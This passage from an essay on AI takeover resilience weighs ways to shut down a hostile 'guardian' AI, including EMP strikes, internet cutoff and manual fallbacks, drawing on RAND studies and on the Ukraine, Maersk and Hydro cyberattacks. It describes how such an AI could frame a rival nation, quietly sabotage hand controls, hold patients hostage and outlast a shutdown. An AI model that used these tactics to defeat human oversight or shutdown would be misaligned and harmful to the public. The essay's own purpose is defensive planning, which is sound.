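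Scattered survivors could do very little to reverse a takeover. By the time they were in hiding, the period when Sotos thinks people could interfere with an AI's plans would be over. They might also be unable to combine what they had saved. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to bring them together. One valley might have a surgeon and another might have antibiotics, with no safe way to travel between them.

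Sienicki and Sienicki add that survival does not make up for permanently losing civilisation or control. Suppose people would survive 60 out of 100 hostile failures, could rebuild in 25 of those, and would regain control in 5. A backup that let people survive 80 failures would be extremely valuable, but they might still regain control in just 5.

They also warn that people who have not recovered by some date may still recover later. Anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains. After a takeover, the explanation would usually be that the AI is still there, so whether the loss is permanent depends largely on how long the AI lasts.

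A hostile superintelligence might fail by itself if it still needed human workers when civilisation collapsed. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of arguments about AI risk, expects a superintelligence to have this weakness and thinks some people would outlive it. The survivors would only need stored food if its power failed within weeks, but if it kept going for six years, they would have to save seed, treat infections and repair pumps without new parts, while avoiding attention.

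Another power might defeat a hostile superintelligence. The Dutch could not have beaten Germany alone, but they regained their country in 1945 because Allied armies defeated it. Survivors of a hostile AI might likewise have to wait for a friendly one to win. If another hostile AI won instead, they might be no better off.

The two sides might also destroy each other. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, imagines American and Chinese AIs doing this in 2030. The AIs do not harm people directly, but almost all advanced technology stops working within hours, leaving humanity with seventeenth-century technology and no way to rebuild what it lost. A reserve with printed manuals, hand-operated equipment and people who know how to use both could make an enormous difference to recovery, even though it would have contributed nothing to defeating either AI.

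If an AI lost interest in people and went into space, or stopped acting once it had achieved its goal, they could rebuild. If it stayed active on Earth, they might be safe only while they were too weak to threaten it, and they would not know how much rebuilding it would allow. It might tolerate a village with a water mill, for example, but not a town with a steelworks and a radio network.

Even without interference, recovery would be slow. A group of 5,000 people growing by 2 percent a year, which is fast for a farming society, would need about 270 years to reach one million. The original reservists would have to leave behind books and tools, and teach skills that about ten generations could pass on.

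## Whether people could switch the AI off and live without it

People would have a better chance of stopping a hostile AI before it takes over, while they can still reach the power stations and networks it runs on. But people need them too, so whether they could switch the AI off depends partly on how long they could manage without them.

### Three ways to stop an AI that has spread

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) imagines an AI that has copied itself around the world, can run without human maintainers and is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers three responses that might work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

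The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its full strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse puts 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long. That can be enough to destroy the small components connected to it, and longer cables pick up higher voltages.

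One explosion does not cover much ground at that strength. A weapon generally has to go off less than 100 kilometres up to produce a full-strength pulse at the surface. The pulse then reaches more than a million square kilometres, but it stays above three-quarters of full strength over only about 100,000. Covering an area $A$ that strongly therefore takes roughly

$$N = \frac{A}{100{,}000\ \text{km}^2}$$

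explosions. Vermeer estimates 50 to 100 for the contiguous United States and about 150 for a tenth of the world's land. They could not all happen at once, because each explosion disturbs the atmosphere and the next pulse needs the air to recover first. Nobody knows how long that takes, and an AI that survived the first pulse would have that time to prepare for the others.

Even 150 nuclear explosions might not disable the AI's computers. A windowless metal building cuts the electromagnetic pulse to a tenth of its strength, and the materials in large data centres may protect the computers inside. Engineers cannot be sure without setting off a real pulse. The power grid is probably easier to damage than the computers, but people need the grid too, and an AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover before people did. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear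 powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer notes that if the AI occupied only a few known data centres, authorities would probably do better to cut the power to those buildings.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI's copies to spread and work together. Large networks constantly send one another lists of the addresses they can reach. If the companies at the core of the internet all withdrew these lists at once, nearly everything would become unreachable, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. The US government has more influence over the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. Without the central servers, most lookups would fail after about a day. People would then struggle to find anything online, but an AI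 could use the numerical addresses directly.

Governments could also disconnect the hardware. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and networks meet at over 1,000 exchange points. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and companies' private links would remain. Disconnection would not destroy the AI, so people would still have to track down every copy and organise the search without the internet.

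The last option is to use other AIs. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply on the AI's computers and use up their processing power, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete its copies. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But people might be unable to control a hunter that had enough freedom to win. Vermeer thinks these tools, though highly speculative, are more likely to work than the other two options. They seem less promising against a guardian, which would already be running in the data centres that the hunter needs.

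Vermeer concludes that existing tools would probably not work reliably and that preventing the crisis is therefore most important. His pessimism depends partly on leaving out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres or splitting up networks, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, although he thinks all of these are probably critical to an overall strategy. He adds that countries that planned together beforehand could respond quickly at local, regional and national levels. His paper is good evidence that one government could not improvise a global off switch, but much weaker evidence that thousands of engineers would fail if each knew which local breaker to open.

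Local switches can also shut down services people need. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, points out that many customers may share a data centre, and that its operators may struggle to tell whose AI is causing trouble. If they cannot stop that AI alone, they have to turn off the whole building, perhaps including a hospital's records. He recommends that operators build ways to act more selectively. This would help with one misbehaving program, but a guardian might run in hundreds of such buildings, alongside almost everything else people use.

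### Finding out who is attacking

Someone also has to decide to cut the power. RAND explored such decisions in four "Robot Insurgency" exercises, which Smith and colleagues ran over a two-month period starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers in two-hour sessions.

The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading worldwide, taking over factories, and not communicating with anyone.

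In every session, the players' choices depended on who they thought the attacker was. If they thought it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they thought it was a terrorist group, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they thought it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so they could have lost the partner they needed most by guessing wrong in the first week.

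A hostile guardian could exploit this by blaming China for a break-in and supplying convincing evidence. Governments would normally ask it who had broken into their networks, since defending networks is part of its job. An offline team of investigators might at least find reasons to doubt its answer.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale. They did not know which ones to unplug first, or what the disruption would do to the country. Their discussions pointed to a need for physical off switches and manual backups. In one session, players noted that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone networks, so officials could not trust the calls they would need to coordinate a shutdown.

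Four short games cannot show how a real government would behave. Their designers also let the players learn the truth after a week, which a superintelligence might prevent. But the players got stuck on some questions that engineers could answer years in advance, such as which systems to unplug first. A list of those systems would be useful even if nobody could identify the attacker.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) find that AI companies' safety frameworks contain no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. People would have given a guardian those resources, so any warning would come after it already controlled them.

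### Making a shutdown affordable

Few governments would shut down power worldwide because they suspected the guardian, since they would be causing a certain disaster to prevent a possible one. *AI Takeover Failsafes*, an online table of 16 ways to stop a hostile AI, describes such a shutdown as the collapse of civilisation. Ventilators would fail at once, refrigerated food would spoil within days, and water treatment would stop. Billions of people would face hunger, cold and disease.

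But if people can pump water, run hospitals and distribute food without shared power and networks, far fewer will die in a shutdown. This may be the best argument for preserving human skills against a hostile superintelligence, because the people who have them do not need to outthink the AI, only to keep others alive while it is off.

Let $p$ be the chance that the guardian is about to attack, $s$ the chance that a shutdown would stop it, $L$ the number of people the attack would kill, and $K$ the number the shutdown would kill. On average, a shutdown saves lives if $p\,s\,L > K$, which means that officials should order one if

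$$p > \frac{K}{s\,L}$$

Suppose an attack would kill a billion people. A long shutdown would kill 100 million if people were unprepared and 5 million if they had good backups. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the number of deaths from a shutdown affects the decision to switch the AI off.

| Chance that a shutdown would stop the AI | Suspicion needed without backups | Suspicion needed with backups |
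|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 20 percent | 1 percent |
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 1 percent | Never worth it | 50 percent |

In the first row, unprepared officials should wait until they think there is at least a 20 percent chance that the guardian is hostile. Prepared officials can act at 1 percent, which might be several days earlier. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly survive a shutdown will prefer the last row. Even in that row, officials with backups might try a shutdown if the evidence was strong, while without backups it would never be worth trying.

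If backups make a shutdown less deadly, people may also use it too readily. They might switch off a loyal guardian because of a false alarm or a rival AI's trick, and then lose its protection. With these numbers, each mistaken shutdown kills a twentieth as many people as before. Better backups would still save lives unless mistakes became 20 times as common, or losing the guardian's protection led to something worse.

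A shutdown also has to last long enough to stop the AI. Suppose the AI's data centres have fuel for five days, but hospitals and waterworks can manage without power for only three. People will have to turn the power back on before the AI stops. If backups let the hospitals and waterworks manage for thirty days, the data centres will run out of fuel first. Better backups would also make it harder for the AI to use patients as hostages, and would support any power station workers who refused to work for it.

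This advantage disappears if the AI has its own power. *AI Takeover Failsafes* suggests that within 10 to 20 years, robots might maintain solar panels and batteries with little human help. That is a guess, but the table is correct that this is the key threshold, because cutting the power would then hurt people and leave the AI running.

People who have kept their skills can also choose gentler ways to shut the AI off. Crews can close a breaker the day after they open it, but a nuclear pulse destroys circuits that someone then has to replace. Officials can justify a shutdown on weaker evidence if they can reverse it.

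Jackson recommends that operators of power, water and communication systems keep manual controls or older equipment that would let them rebuild without AI. He is concerned mainly with accidents and misuse, and he accepts that these fallbacks cost money and are less efficient. But operators will have no fallback if engineers redesign a system so that it cannot work without AI.

### The Ukrainian blackout of 2015

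At about 3:30 pm on 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw their cursors move by themselves and open the breakers at their substations. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), hackers attacked three regional companies that afternoon, opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by a security training firm and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, counts at least 27 substations but says the true number is probably higher.

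The hackers probably first broke in through emails in May 2014, 575 days before the blackout, and they planned for the companies' response. They corrupted the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. SANS and E-ISAC call this "blowing the bridges". The hackers also wiped computers, set backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls. A US government team later interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The resulting report from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, concludes that the hackers were trying to interfere with the repairs they expected. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers.

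Engineers drove to the substations and operated them by hand, and power was back within six hours. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely, so their staff kept running the substations manually.

The engineers could do this because the equipment was old. Behr and Sobczak (2016) report in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. E&E News, which published the article, quotes a US official who credited people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". Ukrainian crews were also used to blackouts from ordinary equipment failures. A highly automated utility that rarely loses power might have neither the manual controls nor the experience.

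This is some of the best evidence that a human backup can work against an opponent who expects it. The hackers had more than a year to prepare, expected the companies to try to restore the power, and did a lot of damage to stop them. The crews still got the power back on in an afternoon and evening.

But SANS and E-ISAC rate the blackout's effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because it affected few of the country's customers and lasted only hours. The rest of the grid was still running, so the crews mostly had to reconnect their substations to an existing supply. After a national blackout, crews would first have to restart the power stations and then keep supply and demand in balance. They would also have to travel to many more substations. If 50 crews each take two hours per substation, including the journey, they can reconnect 50 substations in two hours, but 5,000 would take them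 more than eight days without sleep.

### Maersk and Norsk Hydro

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping group Maersk. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. During those ten days, employees handled about 80 percent of the usual volume by hand. The attack cost Maersk up to $300 million.

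Maersk's staff could take bookings by phone and write down what was in a container, but they could not recreate by hand the directory that the network used to identify its users. The malware had wiped every copy except one on a machine in Ghana, and Maersk recovered quickly partly because a power cut had taken that machine offline before the attack.

In March 2019, ransomware locked computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company refused to pay and switched to manual work wherever it could. Its smelters kept running. The division that shapes aluminium into parts fell to about half its normal output and recovered to 70 or 80 percent within about a week, although its building products unit had almost stopped. Workers relied on printed orders and on colleagues who remembered how to run the machines without the network, including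 some who came out of retirement. Hydro estimated that the first week cost it 300 to 350 million kroner, or about $40 million.

Both companies kept most of their work going with methods that few of their younger employees had ever used. But Hydro's retired workers will not be available forever. If a guardian has run a plant for thirty years, there may be nobody left who remembers how to run it any other way, unless people have deliberately maintained the skill.

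### What the hackers left working

All of these attackers were human, and none of them kept attacking while their victims recovered. The hackers in Ukraine did not keep opening the breakers as crews closed them, or attack the trucks on the road. NotPetya spread automatically, and nobody adapted it to Maersk's repairs. Hydro's attackers wanted a ransom and had no reason to hurt anyone. A hostile AI could watch the crews' progress and respond to it every minute.

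Most of the world outside these companies also kept working. The Ukrainian crews could buy fuel, Maersk could order new computers, and Hydro's staff could use their own phones. Banks still processed everyone's wages. A hostile guardian might disrupt all of these services at once, or people might have to shut them down to stop it.

When services depend on one another, losses that each company could survive alone do much more harm together. Suppose a hospital needs power, water, fuel, medicines and staff, and manual work provides each of them on 70 percent of days. If the shortages are independent, the hospital has all five on only 17 percent of days. Stocks of fuel and medicine would help on days when deliveries failed.

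Maersk and Hydro also had to hold out only until they had repaired their computers. If a hostile AI were still active somewhere, it might take over the repaired computers too. People might have to keep the networks off until they had found every copy of the AI, which could take months or years. The Ukrainian companies ran their substations by hand for over two months, but the rest of the country's computers were working normally.

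In one respect, people might do better than these cases suggest. The attacks took all three victims by surprise, and Maersk had to invent most of its manual methods on the spot. People who chose when to shut down a guardian could fill water tanks, move patients and hand out radios first. But the guardian would probably notice these preparations and might attack before they were complete. It would be safer to keep the tanks full and the radios handed out all the time, so that the guardian would notice nothing unusual before the breakers opened in a real shutdown.

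### A fallback the guardian can see coming

Because a guardian works inside the system, it would know that people might try to switch it off. It could disable their fallback first, and switching it off would then be as deadly as if they had never prepared.

The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid also expected engineers to fall back on manual control. They wrecked almost everything they could reach through the network, but they could not stop engineers from closing a breaker by hand because the hand controls were not on the network. The useful features of a reserve are therefore those that remain hard to attack even when the guardian knows all about them.

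A guardian cannot operate or break a hand-operated lever remotely, so it needs a robot or a person at each site. But it may be able to remove the levers more slowly by recommending better equipment. Each upgrade might save money and prevent accidents, and after fifteen years there might be no levers left. Governments could guard against this by approving new equipment only after engineers have shown they can run it with the guardian disconnected.

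Dispersing repair crews and their spare parts also forces the guardian to act in many places. It could destroy a central warehouse with one fire, but it would have to attack hundreds of towns to stop crews who live near their substations and keep parts at home. Dispersing them does not help if all the parts share a hidden defect, or if a pathogen reaches every town.

Nobody can erase or rewrite a printed wiring diagram over a network, and crews can read one by torchlight. But printed diagrams go out of date, and one drawn by the AI may already contain a mistake that the crew might not find until they connect the wrong cable. They can trust the diagram only after using it on the real equipment.

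This is one reason why regular practice may matter more than anything else in the reserve. It keeps people's skills fresh and also uncovers sabotage. Suppose a guardian secretly disables 2 percent of the working hand controls every month. If nobody tests them, the share still working after $m$ months is

$$0.98^m$$

which is only 30 percent after five years. If crews test every control twice a year and repair whatever is broken, the share never falls below 89 percent. A guardian could answer by leaving the controls alone until the week before it attacked, but it would then have to sabotage thousands of them in a few days, when people would be more likely to notice.

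The drills have to be realistic. CISA advises companies to rehearse plans for when their own control system is working against them. A crew might practise with screens that show false readings, or with no screens at all. SANS and E-ISAC add that attackers may deliberately make the next attack different from the last, so crews should train for several kinds of attack. A full test would require cutting power to a real town for a day or more, which would be unpopular and might injure someone. It would also show the guardian what the crews could do.

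Crews also need permission to act without orders, because a guardian could forge messages from their headquarters or block the real ones. For example, a crew might have standing instructions to disconnect the local data centre if it lost contact for 24 hours and two neighbouring towns confirmed by radio that they had too. Such a rule would sometimes cause a shutdown after an ordinary storm. The guardian would also know from the rule what to avoid, and might keep the phones working until the last moment.

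Other precautions would help much less. Backup copies of software are useless if they sit on the same network as the originals, as Maersk nearly found out. Manuals that nobody has ever followed and equipment that only the guardian can repair are also little help.

The better features can't protect a truck on the road from an armed drone, but they would prevent the guardian from defeating the crews through the network alone. It would have to send machines or people to thousands of places, which takes time and is hard to hide. A guardian that only watches hospital data, defends networks and balances the grid might not have enough machines or people to do this. One with the massive robot force that Goertzel imagined could station a machine at every substation before the first crew arrived.
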